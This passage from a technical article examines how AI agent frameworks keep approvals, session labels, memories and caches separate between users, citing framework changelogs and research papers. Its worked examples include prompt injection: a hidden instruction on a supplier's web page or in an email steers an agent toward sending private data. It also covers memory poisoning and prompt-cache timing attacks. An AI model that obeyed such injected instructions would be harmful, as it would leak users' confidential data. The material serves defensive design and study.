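Microsoft also changed several user interface packages that autumn. One change (#9180) limits each approval to its own conversation in DevUI. Developers use DevUI to try out agents, so a mix-up there would probably have involved two conversations of the same person.

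In AG-UI, a thread is a conversation and an interrupt is a question that pauses a run. Version 1.22.0 made two related changes to the AG-UI package. One of them, #9365, binds each workflow interrupt to its thread, so an answer from one thread can't resume a workflow that paused in another.

This doesn't establish who sent the answer. Microsoft warns that a thread identifier gives no right to use the thread. Since version 1.23.0, developers have had to either supply a function that returns the caller's authorization scope or declare that the service has a single user (#9413). The scope must also be narrow enough to separate users. In Microsoft's API key example, everyone with the key gets the same scope, so Alice and Bob would need separate keys or another form of login.

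The other change in version 1.22.0, #9368, protects approval records from being replaced through Shared State, which is data that a web page and an agent can both edit. The page sends this data with each request, and the server makes it available in the session's `state` dictionary, which can also hold approval records. Before the change, data from the page could replace those records, so a user in their own session could have granted an approval that the company reserved for somebody else. The server now ignores approval entries from the page and keeps its own.

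Change #10035 in version 1.25.0 addresses the fault most like Alice's "always allow" applying to Bob's calls. A workflow can contain an agent that keeps one `AgentSession` between runs. According to Microsoft, this session holds the history, pending approvals and "always approve" rules, but it isn't tied to a caller. A server that used one such workflow for everybody would therefore have shared all three among its users. The AG-UI package now reserves the agent's session for the first authorization scope that uses it and stops runs from other scopes before they reach the model.

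This check tracks objects in memory. If two scopes load the same saved session from storage, each gets a new object with the same contents, and the check doesn't detect the overlap. Developers still have to store each session under a key that includes its owner.

### Approvals between an agent and its helpers

An agent can use another agent as a tool, for instance to research a supplier before the first agent writes to them. Alice started only one task, but two agents now make tool calls on her behalf, and the program has to decide whether an approval given to one covers the other.

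OpenAI's library handles the whole task as one run. If the inner agent needs approval, the request appears on the outer run, and the answer goes into the outer run's state. Microsoft's Python framework separates the two agents more strictly. Version 1.26.0 isolates run-level approval state when an agent serves as a tool (#10226), so Alice's approval for her main assistant should no longer affect the helper, or vice versa.

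*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of this separation. Its system checks an agent's tool calls against information-flow labels. When a call fails the check, an authority can issue a ruling that permits it. The authority may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and it can permit only what preset limits allow. Each ruling covers one exact call in one run and can be used only once. It doesn't relax the label, so a later call with the same problem needs another ruling.

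APPA also lets an agent create a branch, a temporary run that can read untrusted text without making the parent run's label stricter. The branch starts with the parent's transcript and label. Pending rulings don't pass between the parent and the branch in either direction.

Suppose Alice's assistant is waiting for permission to send the budget, and a branch reads the supplier's website. A hidden instruction on the site may take control of the branch. If the branch inherited the pending permission, it could use it under the attacker's influence, which Alice didn't know about when she considered the request. A permission pending in the branch should not pass to the parent either, because the parent may not have read the text that made the call reasonable.

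A branch can still return information to its parent. If the information is confidential and the parent accepts it, the parent's label becomes stricter. A later call that would send data to someone outside the permitted readers then needs its own ruling, even if the branch already obtained one for the same recipient.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on 24 existing security tasks and 20 corporate tasks they wrote themselves. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected episodes, and the agents completed 64.2% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt. On the corporate tasks, attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of episodes under two FIDES configurations the researchers built for comparison. Those configurations lacked the rules about exact recipients, required steps and outside approval that many of the tasks tested, so the figures don't show how well FIDES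 would do with a policy written for these tasks.

The experiments also didn't put two users on one shared server. They are evidence that APPA resists manipulation of a single user's agent. The claim that it keeps approvals separate between runs depends on a proof, which assumes that the code is correct and the tools are described accurately.

Strict separation requires more approvals. If ten branches each need permission for an exceptional call, APPA requires ten rulings, whereas one `alwaysApprove` in OpenAI's library can cover every later call to the same tool in the run. Using fewer branches also has a drawback, since the agent running GPT-5.6 Luna completed 56.5% of the corporate tasks without branches and 88% with them.

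Fixed rules can settle some of these questions without involving Alice. Others arise because a model repeats a refused call, so Microsoft's .NET samples now give the model an explicit reason not to retry (#10095). A person still needs to read the remaining questions carefully. Kravchenko and colleagues leave approval fatigue, the tendency to accept repeated requests without reading them, to future work.

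## How does an agent lose track of which conversation it is in?

A label describes what the model has read in a conversation, and an approval applies to a call made from a conversation. Both protect Alice only if the server can match her next request to the right conversation. This can be hard because one task may involve an application, a model provider, a tool server and somebody else's agent, and each may identify the conversation differently.

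Session identity drift occurs when the application's session record and the provider's conversation no longer describe the same history. It can happen even when no one confuses Alice with Bob, because Alice's session can hold a label for one version of her conversation while the model reads another.

### Five identifiers for one task

| Identifier | Who usually issues it | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
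| Agent Framework's `session_id` | The application | The local record of the conversation |
| OpenAI's conversation identifier | The model provider | A stored conversation that grows with every message |
| OpenAI's previous-response identifier | The model provider | The stored history up to one particular reply |
| `Mcp-Session-Id` | The tool server, under MCP revisions before July 2026 | Whatever the server remembers about one client |
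| A2A's `contextId` | The remote agent | A series of related exchanges with that agent |

The two OpenAI identifiers behave differently. Microsoft (2026) explains in its post on chat storage that OpenAI's Responses API by default stores each reply with its history and gives the reply its own identifier. A later request can continue from any earlier reply, so a conversation can branch. An application can instead use a single linear conversation, whose identifier stays the same as messages are added.

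According to the API reference on Mintlify, Agent Framework's `service_session_id`, which holds the provider's identifier, can change after the application creates the session. The local `session_id` may therefore stay the same for weeks while `service_session_id` changes with every reply.

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that separately run agents use to give each other work. Microsoft's .NET framework can create a session from a `contextId` and a `taskId`, which identifies one piece of work. The remote agent must also keep its callers separate. The changelog of Amazon's Strands Agents lists two A2A fixes, one that isolates the agent's context between callers and one that isolates conversation state between contexts.

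Microsoft's examples show two ways to restore a session in Agent Framework. Developers can load a saved copy of the whole session, which includes the local `state` dictionary, or call `get_session` with the provider's conversation identifier, which gives access only to the history on the provider's servers. With the second method, any labels or pending approvals that the application kept locally are missing unless it restores them separately.

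### How the histories come apart

The most routine cause is that the provider issues a new identifier with each reply, and the server has to save it. If the server crashes after Alice receives a reply but before it saves the new identifier, her next request continues from the older reply, and the model has no record of the answer she read. If the server saves the identifier and the label in separate steps, a crash between them can leave a new history with an old label. Microsoft advises developers to keep provider-specific identifiers in the session state, which makes it easier to save both at once.

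Branching is a normal feature that can also make an agent lose track of which conversation it is in. If Alice clicks "try again", the application continues from an earlier reply and abandons the later ones. Keeping the abandoned branch's label is safe if it is stricter than the earlier label, but it may block calls unnecessarily. Restoring the earlier label is correct for the new branch, but it becomes wrong if she returns to the abandoned branch. The application needs a separate label for each reply it can continue from.

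Long conversations also need trimming or summarising, because a model can read only a limited amount of text. The provider decides what to drop if it stores the history; otherwise the application's developer has to choose a method. Deleting a message doesn't make the old label too lenient, but it can separate records that belong together. For example, if the server deletes a tool call but keeps the approval, there is no record of what the person approved. Version 1.26.0 of the Python framework keeps calls, results and approvals together when it trims history in Redis (#9890), according to Releasebot.

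Sometimes the application and the provider both keep a conversation history. he-yufeng (2026) proposed a fix for a .NET bug in which the framework kept using its in-memory history even though the provider was also storing the conversation. Two copies with different trimming rules will eventually differ, so a label computed from one may not describe the other.

A browser can also change the conversation history. Web pages built on AG-UI, the interface protocol from the approval examples, may send the entire conversation back with each request. In pull request #6471, which Microsoft merged in June 2026, the developer moonbox3 pointed out that this makes the page's copy the authoritative one, so a tampered transcript can reach the agent. For example, a user could delete an untrusted email from the transcript or add a tool result that no tool returned. The pull request lets a server save its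 own snapshots of each thread, but developers must turn this on.

The last cause is a nested agent. Suppose Alice's assistant uses a research agent as a tool, and both share the same `AgentSession`. Microsoft's Python framework has an option for this, since two agents on one task may need the same state. When the provider replies to the research agent, the framework writes that reply's identifier into `service_session_id`, replacing the assistant's own.

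When the assistant then sends the research result to the model, the request continues the wrong conversation. The provider may reject it because that conversation doesn't contain the tool call that the result answers. It is more dangerous if Alice's next question succeeds and continues the research agent's conversation, which includes web pages that her assistant's label doesn't cover.

Version 1.21.0 of the framework, from 8 October 2026, isolates "provider-owned service session state" when one agent serves as another's tool (#8853). The change covers the core package and the packages for GitHub Copilot and Foundry, Microsoft's AI hosting service. The entry doesn't describe a failure, so the sequence above is only an example of what this isolation would prevent.

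Agno had a similar fault in its traces, the records developers use to reconstruct a run. Agno's *Keep parent trace attribution correct when spans share a trace* (2026) describes how a child agent's entries overwrote the session identifier on the parent's trace. The fix changes only these records, but an investigator relying on the old ones would have looked in the wrong session.

### One label and two histories

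The following example uses a linear conversation and a server that keeps labels in its local session records. It is deliberately simple and does not describe Microsoft's code. As before, `send_message` can take private data but cannot run in an untrusted context.

Alice starts a conversation on her laptop, and the provider stores it under the identifier `conv_7`. She then opens the same conversation on her phone, where the application creates a second local session from that identifier.

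| Event | What the provider's history contains | Laptop's label | Phone's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the laptop, the assistant reads the travel policy | Policy | trusted, private | |
| Alice opens `conv_7` on her phone | Policy | trusted, private | trusted, public |
| On the phone, the assistant reads a supplier's email with a hidden instruction | Policy and email | trusted, private | untrusted, public |
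| On the laptop, Alice asks another question, and the model follows the instruction and requests `send_message` | Policy and email | trusted, private: the check permits the call | untrusted, public |

The correct label at the end is (untrusted, private), but the phone's label misses the private policy and the laptop's label misses the email. If the model had followed the instruction on the phone, the check would have blocked the call. The call ran because Alice went back to her laptop, where the provider included the email in the history but the local label didn't account for it.

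Let `H` be the history for which the laptop recorded its label, and `H'` the history that the model actually reads. A recorded label is safe to use only if it is at least as strict as the correct one:

```
ℓ  = join of the labels of all messages in H     (what the laptop recorded)
ℓ' = join of the labels of all messages in H'    (what the label should be)
the recorded label is safe only if ℓ' ⊑ ℓ
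```

This condition holds if `H'` is `H` with some messages removed, but it can fail if somebody adds or changes a message. Here, `H'` contains the email and `H` doesn't, so `ℓ'` is untrusted while `ℓ` is trusted.

An ownership check would not catch the mismatch, because every request came from Alice. Comparing conversation identifiers wouldn't either, because both devices correctly sent `conv_7`. The server has to compare the histories themselves. It can do this with a digest, a short value computed from the exact text of all the messages, which in practice changes if anyone adds, removes or edits one:

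```
def label_for(record, user, history):
    if record.owner != user: refuse()
    if record.digest != digest(history): refuse()
    return record.label
```

The digest recorded on the laptop covers only the travel policy and the messages around it. The provider's history now also contains the email, so the digests differ and the server stops before the model reads anything. The server could instead continue with the strictest possible label, but Alice's assistant would then refuse most actions.

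This check works only if the application can see the provider's history. Even then, the phone could add the email after the laptop's check but before the model reads the conversation, the same kind of timing fault as with approvals. Response identifiers make mismatches easier to detect because each one refers to the history up to a fixed reply. If the laptop's label belongs to reply 1 and a request continues from reply 2, the server can detect the mismatch by comparing the two identifiers.

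### The repairs in version 1.26.0

According to Releasebot, Microsoft released three changes to FIDES on 13 November 2026 that deal with mismatches of this kind.

Change #9877 comes closest to the laptop example. It binds FIDES's policy state to the "effective service-history continuation", which appears to mean the point in the provider's stored history from which the next request will continue. It also requires the local records to cover that history exactly. If the continuation is opaque, changed, malformed or only partly archived, the framework rejects it before running an approved call or sending anything to the model.

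The word "exactly" makes this rule stricter than the condition for labels, which would still be safe if messages were removed from the history. The stricter rule makes sense because FIDES's state also includes approvals. Suppose Alice tells her assistant not to contact a certain supplier, then approves a message to "the supplier we discussed". If her instruction disappears from the history, the label is still safe, but the model may understand the rest of the task differently.

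An application that lets people continue one provider conversation on two devices may now get errors where it previously seemed to work. Its developer can avoid them by storing the history and the labels together on the application's own server and using that record for both devices. OpenAI's Responses API supports this with the setting `store=false`. The developer then has to include the relevant history in each request and trim it as needed.

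Since change #9876, the framework conservatively classifies any message in the history that arrives without a provenance stamp, a record of where the framework got the message. A tool result that Alice's browser sends back can no longer count as trusted just because it looks like an ordinary part of the conversation. Conversations saved before the upgrade presumably lack stamps too, so some of them may become more restricted.

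The same change binds approvals to "canonical stored calls", so an edited transcript from the browser should not alter what Alice approved. It also ties the approval to the session snapshot from when the run paused and to the "exact live controls", which are probably the tool limits and policies in force. If so, changing them would invalidate the approval.

A stamp is useful only if it survives conversion between formats. AG-UI represents messages differently from the framework's core, and a converter that copies only the text would drop the stamp. Under #9876, losing the stamp would be safe but would block legitimate calls. Replacing it with a guess could be worse. Change #9878 preserves the provenance of the server's own thread snapshots when the AG-UI package converts the history.

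Some tools run in the browser, so the client sends their results to the server mid-conversation. Change #9878 excludes these new results from the coverage that FIDES restores from a snapshot. Otherwise, the framework could rely on an old label to trust text that the browser has just supplied. The framework also adds new provenance data before it saves the snapshot for a run awaiting approval, and it fails closed if the provider's history is unavailable.

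The change also raised the minimum version of a supporting library, so that "private replay sentinels" keep their identity when the framework copies a message. A sentinel is a unique object in memory that code recognises by its identity rather than its contents, so the framework would not recognise a duplicate. The AG-UI, OpenAI, Redis and GitHub Copilot packages all require the 1.26 core for parts of this release, so developers should upgrade them together.

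### Sessions with tool servers

The connection between an agent and its tools can also keep state from earlier requests. Older versions of MCP let a server choose whether to assign a client a session ID, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. If the server assigned an `Mcp-Session-Id` at the start, the client had to include it in every later request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server might use that ID to keep track of an open browser, a shopping cart or the name of the selected database.

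*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed these sessions, found that clients differed in what they treated as a session. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call. Most desktop programs opened one at launch and used it until they closed, and web clients typically opened one per page load. There was no convention for whether a subagent shared its parent's session. A server's developer therefore couldn't know whether a database selection would last for one call or carry over into Alice's next, unrelated conversation.

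Agent Framework had a version of this problem in declarative workflows, which developers define in a configuration file rather than in code. The component that calls MCP tools used to cache sessions. Suppose Alice's workflow selects the payroll database, and Bob's workflow then gets the same cached session. His request to list the tables would return the payroll tables, even though his workflow doesn't refer to payroll.

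Since version 1.25.0, the Python framework has opened and closed a new MCP session for every invocation, even one that only lists the available tools (#8662). Microsoft describes this as a security fix that prevents workflows from sharing MCP state. The .NET framework made the same change in version 1.28.0 (#9722). Its old handler could reuse a session across calls, approval waits and reloads of a saved workflow, so one session could last for days.

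A developer can still reuse the underlying HTTP connections to save time, but a reused connection can carry another user's login, as the Traefik flaw showed. Microsoft tells .NET developers to limit the lifetime of pooled connections and to bind authentication to the server it is meant for.

Fresh sessions break workflows that rely on state the server kept from earlier steps. If one step logs in to a website through a browser tool and the next step downloads an invoice, the second step now starts without the open browser. The same happens if the workflow pauses between the two steps for Alice to approve the download. Microsoft offers two ways to restore continuity. The developer can have the server return an explicit handle, an identifier for the browser that later steps pass back. Or the developer can write a custom handler that keeps a session for a clearly defined scope.

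Outside declarative workflows, agents can still keep an MCP connection open for longer, and change #10147 addresses the identity headers on these connections. If the headers belong to the connection, Bob's request can replace Alice's headers while her request is still waiting to be sent. Version 1.25.0 instead attaches the headers to each outgoing request. Requests with the same effective headers can run at the same time, and the framework isolates requests that change the identity.

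Sending the correct headers for each user doesn't separate the session state a server stores. If Alice and Bob share an MCP session, Bob's query may be sent under his own name and still reach the database that Alice selected. Microsoft warns that applications must order operations themselves when those operations depend on shared session state. Ordering can keep one user's steps from overlapping, but Bob's query would still use the database Alice selected, so two users need separate sessions or explicit handles.

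Most servers may need little work to adapt. Alexander reports an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, 90% of which did not refer to the session identifier in their application code. Another 2.5% stored application state under it, and 0.5% tied parts of their login process to it. A language model sorted the repositories, so these shares are approximate. They may also miss programs that keep their state in a process on the user's own computer, without any session identifier.

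### Sessions and authentication in the current MCP specification

The 28 July 2026 revision of MCP removes sessions. It drops both the `Mcp-Session-Id` header and the opening handshake, according to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026). Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a server can handle it. Clients should also identify themselves, but the example in the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement gives only a program name, "my-app", which doesn't identify a user such as Alice.

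Alice's identity comes from an access token, a credential that an authorization server issues for use at a particular MCP server. A protected server accepts these tokens under the OAuth 2.1 standard. The Model Context Protocol (2025) already required authorization in every HTTP request, even within one session, and Alexander says the later rewording did not change the meaning. But Alexander notes that the session manager in the Python library looked up sessions by identifier alone, without checking that the caller had created the session. Anyone with their own login who obtained Alice's session identifier could therefore take over her session.

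Servers that need to remember something between calls now use explicit handles. A tool such as `create_basket` returns an identifier, and the model includes it in later calls. Handles also allow finer control than sessions did. In Alexander's example, several subagents shop for one order and need a shared basket but separate browsers. A shared session would force them to share a browser too, and separate sessions would give each its own basket. With handles, the main agent can pass the same basket handle to every subagent while each creates its own browser.

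However, the model can see and repeat a handle, so the handle may end up in a chat log, a subagent's instructions or a shared document. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. Servers that implement authorization must verify every request. They should also store the state under a key such as `<user_id>:<handle>`, taking the user from the verified token, and refuse the handle if anyone else presents it. As with the isolation key, keeping the two values in separate fields is safer because a user identifier might contain a colon.

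Descope, a company that sells login software, points out that the rule is almost the same as the one for session identifiers, but that a different layer now creates the identifier. It used to come from the MCP transport, where developers expected to find security code. A basket identifier comes from the server's own business logic, where a developer may not realise that it needs an ownership check.

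A server without authorization has no user identity to check a handle against, so anyone with the handle can use it. Alexander recommends giving such handles at least 128 bits of secure randomness and a limited lifetime.

If a tool needs Alice's consent halfway through a call, the server now returns a request for input, and the client repeats the original call with her answer attached. Because the server may have kept no record of the first attempt, it should check that the repeated call has the same arguments she saw, for instance by including a signed digest of them in the data that the client sends back.

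A broken connection can also cause a repeated call. The new revision no longer lets a client resume an interrupted response, so the client must resend the request under a new number. If the server sent Alice's message before the connection failed, the second request could send it again. A single-use approval prevents this only if the server that sends the message can recognise both requests as the same approved action.

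Older servers will keep their sessions for some time. Clients that support both revisions use the old protocol with a server that hasn't adopted the new one, and Agent Framework's .NET handler negotiates the version by default. The same agent may therefore use handles with one tool server and hidden session state with another, and its developer has to check ownership for both.

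## What still crosses between users through shared memory and caches?

Even if the company assistant keeps every label, approval and conversation identifier in the right session, Alice's and Bob's sessions still share some stores, often on purpose. Remembering things between conversations makes the assistant more useful, and reusing work across users makes the server faster and cheaper to run.

| Shared store | What it holds | What can cross between users |
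|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Facts, preferences and methods from earlier conversations | One user's facts or habits |
| Search index | Passages from documents and memories, arranged for fast lookup | Passages that the searcher has no right to read |
| Answer cache | Finished answers to earlier questions | An answer meant for somebody else |
| Prompt cache | The model's intermediate results for the beginnings of earlier prompts | The fact that somebody sent the same text |

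Microsoft distinguishes short-term memory, which belongs to a session, from long-term memory, which context providers supply and sessions typically share. In one of Microsoft's examples, the developer gives the provider a stable `user_id`, so Alice's new session can recall what she told the assistant last month. The `user_id`, rather than the session object, then separates her memories from Bob's.

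### Two names for one memory

The `user_id` serves as an isolation key, and it works only if the store treats different keys as different. Search software often ignores capital letters and punctuation, because someone who searches for "e-mail" also wants to find "E-Mail". That is a bad way to compare people. Suppose two employees have the identifiers `Li-Na` and `li.na`:

```
"Li-Na"  →  li na
"li.na"  →  li na
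```

Both employees now share the same memory. The assistant may retrieve one person's salary or medical appointment and treat it as a fact about the other. The application passed the correct identifiers, so its logs would look normal, and a test with `user1` and `user2` would pass.

Version 1.24.0 of Microsoft's Python framework, released on 30 October 2026, fixes a fault of this kind in `RedisContextProvider` (#9461), according to Releasebot. The provider stores memories in Redis, the database involved in ChatGPT's 2023 leak. It now preserves capital letters and punctuation in the names that define a memory's scope, and it enforces that scope when saving memories as well as when searching them. Enforcing it only on searches would not be enough, because a memory saved without an owner could appear in any user's results or never be found. The release notes report no case in which one user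 received another's memories.

The new version doesn't accept an old index, and the overwrite option doesn't convert it, so operators have to delete the old index and its data, then reload the memories. Reloading separates the users only if the original records still show which user owned each memory.

Microsoft's *agent-framework-redis 1.0.0b261112* (2026), the notes for the Redis package, describes the old key for conversation history as a prefix followed by the session identifier, or by the word `default` if there was none. All conversations without an identifier could therefore end up in one record. The new key combines the application, tenant, agent, provider and session, and encodes each part separately. The provider requires an application and a session identifier. The key doesn't include the user, so the application must still check ownership.

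A missing key can also make a deletion too broad. Since version 1.28.0, the .NET framework has refused to clear memories in the Mem0 memory service if every scope identifier is blank (#10109). Microsoft's newer file-based memory limits each memory to one session unless the developer sets a wider scope. If the developer forgets this setting, the assistant won't carry memories from one session to the next, which users will notice but which doesn't harm anyone's privacy.

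### Good advice for the wrong person

Shared memory can cause errors even if every key works. A team may want its agent to reuse what it learned from one colleague when it helps another, but that information may be right only for the first person. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem and calls it unintentional cross-user contamination.

The experiments used two agents, both running GPT-4o. The first, EHRAgent, answers questions about patient records by writing code. It saves each question in a shared memory, together with background knowledge and the code that answered it, and uses similar entries as examples for later questions. Its patient records came from MIMIC-III and eICU, two public intensive-care databases. The second agent works in a simulated Slack workspace, using the MURMUR framework, and reads the full history of all users' conversations.

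| Type of contamination | What the agent carries over | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The meaning of a term | One user counts microbiology cultures as lab tests, and they then appear in another user's list of common lab tests |
| Transformation | A way of processing results | One user wants only "zero" or "nonzero", and another who asks for a number of hospital visits gets "nonzero" instead of 1 |
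| Procedural | A way of working | One user counts each patient once per procedure, and the agent ranks procedures the same way for another |

The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, all reasonable in their original setting, and paired each with up to three later tasks from other users. They kept only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the earlier conversation, and ran each pair three times. The contamination rate is the share of these runs in which the earlier conversation changed the outcome.

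They then tried cleaning the shared state. Before the agent saved a conversation, GPT-4o rewrote it to keep the reusable content and remove personal preferences, local definitions and special procedures. If GPT-4o couldn't separate the two, the agent saved nothing. The table gives the rates before and after cleaning.

| Dataset | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
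| MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |
| eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
| Slack | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |

Cleaning worked well in Slack because the conventions existed only as text. EHRAgent also saved code, which the cleaning left unchanged. One user asked for only the size of the change in a patient's respiration, and the agent saved code that subtracted the lowest value from the highest. The cleaning removed the size-only request from the question but kept this calculation. A later user who asked for the ordinary change, the last value minus the first, got 26 instead of −1. The saved code was a poor answer even to the original request, since a change of −1 has a size of 1. Shared memory can therefore spread mistakes as well as local conventions.

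Some conventions are easier to find in code than others. Rounding may be a single function call, but a procedure can shape the whole program. This difference helps explain why procedural contamination barely fell on MIMIC-III. Yang and colleagues also think the agent copied saved code more often with MIMIC-III than with eICU because MIMIC-III's database is more complex.

Without cleaning, 98% of the failures on eICU were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers. A doctor will ask again after getting no answer but has little reason to check a plausible number. On MIMIC-III, wrong answers made up 59% of the failures, because the copied code more often failed to run.

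These rates apply once the agent has retrieved a misleading example. EHRAgent's memory held only five entries, the agent retrieved four of them for each question, and the researchers chose later questions to resemble the earlier one. In a hospital's memory of thousands of entries, the agent might rarely retrieve a particular bad example, or it could retrieve it every day if the question is common.

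The agents in these experiments were supposed to share what they learned between users, so isolation did not fail. They went wrong by applying one user's convention where it didn't hold. Giving each user a private memory would prevent this, but colleagues would no longer benefit from each other's work. Integrity and confidentiality labels wouldn't help much, because the convention comes from a trusted colleague and a definition of "lab test" isn't secret.

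The stored entry has no record of when it applies, such as "for the clinical dashboard only". Yang and colleagues suggest recording the user, task and scope with each entry, checking an entry again before another user's task relies on it, and writing new code from a cleaned description instead of reusing the old code. These measures might also limit deliberate abuse. Earlier work they cite showed that an attacker can poison a shared memory by asking ordinary questions.

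### Labels on single memories

Memories that contain private or untrusted text still need labels, and the labels have to last as long as the memories do. The simplest method is to give everything saved from a session that session's context label. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for an agent operating system, uses a small example to show why this works badly.

| Content of the session | Label |
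|---|---|
| A preference the user stated | trusted, public |
| A private email | trusted, secret |
| An excerpt from a web page | untrusted, public |
| All three combined | untrusted, secret |

The combined label is correct for the session as a whole under the usual rule for joining labels. But if the preference is that Alice likes morning meetings, a calendar tool that requires trusted input would refuse it because of that label. One web page is enough to make most of the session's memory unusable by such tools.

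AgentKernel therefore labels each memory separately. It divides the conversation into segments with known sources, picks out possible memories, and determines which segments support each one. It then looks for the least strict label that keeps the memory valid. Alice's preference stays (trusted, public), while a note that draws on both the email and the web page becomes (untrusted, secret).

The hard step is deciding which segments support a memory. An attacker could write a web page that reads like something Alice said about herself, and the system might attribute the resulting memory to her. The memory's label would then be too lenient. Labeling the whole session avoids this error, but Zou and colleagues accept the risk to keep memory usable, and rely on separate limits on what the agent's tools can do. The risk is greater than within one conversation because a wrongly trusted memory can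 influence Alice's sessions for months.

The label (trusted, secret) doesn't identify whether a memory belongs to Alice or Bob. AgentKernel keeps memories private by default and requires explicit permission before one agent shares them with another. A server where one agent serves many users would need the same rule between users.

*SPA* describes a way to label stored results without guessing at their sources. SPA's planner, a language model, writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and the plan lists the values that each step uses. Ordinary software can therefore work out each result's label from the labels of its inputs. When Alice makes a later request, the planner sees a description of each stored result but not its contents. The software fetches the contents and restores their original label only while it carries out the plan.

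Suppose Alice asks the assistant on Monday to save the details of an invoice in which a fraudster has put their own account number. On Tuesday she asks the assistant to pay it. The account number is still untrusted, so a payment tool that requires trusted input rejects it, even though the plan is what Alice wanted.

To test this, the researchers split 97 tasks from AgentDojo into successive requests and added attacks.

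| What the planner sees of stored results | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents and descriptions | Off | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Descriptions only | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Descriptions only | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Turning on the checks reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half, and almost no attacks succeeded even without them. According to SPA's evaluation, the benchmark's attack is a weak test of instructions or values that wait in memory, so the experiment is much better evidence of how labels reduce task completion than of how well they protect users. Most of the lost tasks legitimately needed outside information for an action that required trusted input, such as paying a genuine invoice. Storage was a smaller problem. When an earlier request had saved a needed result, later plans retrieved it 89.9% of the time with the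 checks on and 95.4% with them off.

The tests cover successive requests from one user. SPA's planner also receives records of earlier requests, so if Alice and Bob shared a store, those records could reveal Alice's requests to Bob's planner even if it couldn't see the results. Each stored result and its description would need an owner before users could share a store.

### Answers without a model call

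An answer cache saves more work than a memory does, because the server returns a finished answer without running the model. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) distinguishes two types. An exact-response cache returns an earlier answer only if the whole prompt is identical to the earlier one. A semantic cache converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns an earlier prompt's answer if the two prompts' lists are close enough.

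Suppose Alice asks "How many days of leave do I have left?" and the server caches the answer, 12. If Bob later asks the same question and the cache matches questions only by their wording, he gets Alice's number. The assistant makes no tool call for Bob, so any label check that runs before tool calls is skipped.

Adding the user's identity to the key prevents this in an exact-response cache. A semantic cache looks for the entry closest in meaning, and Addagada points out that a secret value in the key doesn't make two similar questions less similar. The server therefore has to limit its search to the user's own entries. It could still keep a shared cache for answers about office opening hours, provided everyone who uses the cache may read everything the model read to produce those answers.

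### What a fast reply reveals

A server must process the whole prompt before a language model can produce its first word. A prompt cache stores the intermediate results, called the key-value (KV) cache, and reuses them when another prompt begins with exactly the same text. This is useful for agents because their prompts usually begin with the same long instructions and tool descriptions. With 2,119 shared tokens (words or parts of words) in the prompt, Addagada's test server took 149.6 milliseconds to produce the first output token without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it.

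Reusing these results only makes Bob's reply start sooner; it doesn't put any of Alice's text into his answer. But if Bob can measure the delay, an unusually fast start suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. He has to guess the text first, and can then use the delay to check his guess.

Guessing a long piece of free text is infeasible. vLLM, a widely used model server, compares prompts in blocks of 16 tokens by default, and an unknown block has about 10⁸³ possibilities. But business software often builds prompts from a fixed template in which only a name or number changes. Addagada notes that checking a particular value then takes a single request, whatever the block size. The result could reveal that somebody has just asked about a certain customer or patient.

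In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. They sent long prompts of random letters from one account, then sent prompts with the same beginning from another, and compared the response times with those for entirely new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers and cache sharing among all customers at seven. After they reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

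A year later, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found that OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept different accounts' caches separate when customers called them directly. Sharing returned when requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that gives its customers access to many providers. OpenRouter normally forwards requests under its own credentials, so each provider treats them as coming from one customer and lets them share a cache. The providers' isolation key separated organisations, but not the individual users behind the gateway.

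At Fireworks, response times clearly showed that OpenRouter's users shared a cache. Groq reported the number of cached tokens in its replies, so timing was unnecessary, and these figures showed sharing throughout the test. OpenAI's figures showed it in 4.8% of requests. Timing alone was less reliable. In one of the direct tests at Groq, cached prompts were slower on average than new ones.

OpenRouter's users were isolated from each other again when they supplied their own provider credentials. Fahey first contacted OpenRouter in November 2025 and received an acknowledgement, but doesn't report a fix. *KeyPooling* (2026) examines the same loss of isolation in other relay services.

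A vendor that runs the company assistant for several customers may, like OpenRouter, call the model under one account. If so, the provider's separation between organisations does not separate Alice's company from its competitor. An attack through the assistant would probably be harder than one through OpenRouter, because users control only part of the prompt and tool calls add noise to the timing. It would be easier if the assistant showed users the provider's count of cached tokens.

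### The price of separate prompt caches

A cache salt is a secret value that the server adds to the cache key, with a different value for each user or tenant. vLLM identifies each block of a prompt by a hash, or digest, of the block's text and the previous block's hash. The server therefore has to add the salt only once, at the beginning:

```
h₀ = H(salt, block₀)
h₁ = H(h₀, block₁)
h₂ = H(h₁, block₂)   and so on
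```

A different salt changes `h₀` and therefore every later hash, so identical prompts from Alice and Bob no longer produce matching hashes. Addagada's software took about 1.3 microseconds longer to compute a salted key than a plain one. The main overhead comes from the server having to process the same instructions again for each user.

In Addagada's measurement, this repetition would add about 117 milliseconds to a user's first request. Later model calls can reuse that user's own cache, so the delay hardly matters in a run that takes minutes. But on a busy server, the extra processing delays other requests, and the duplicate copies take up memory. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, found that defences that separate users' caches raised the median wait for the first token by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load. On smaller models, the wait grew several-fold as the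 load rose.

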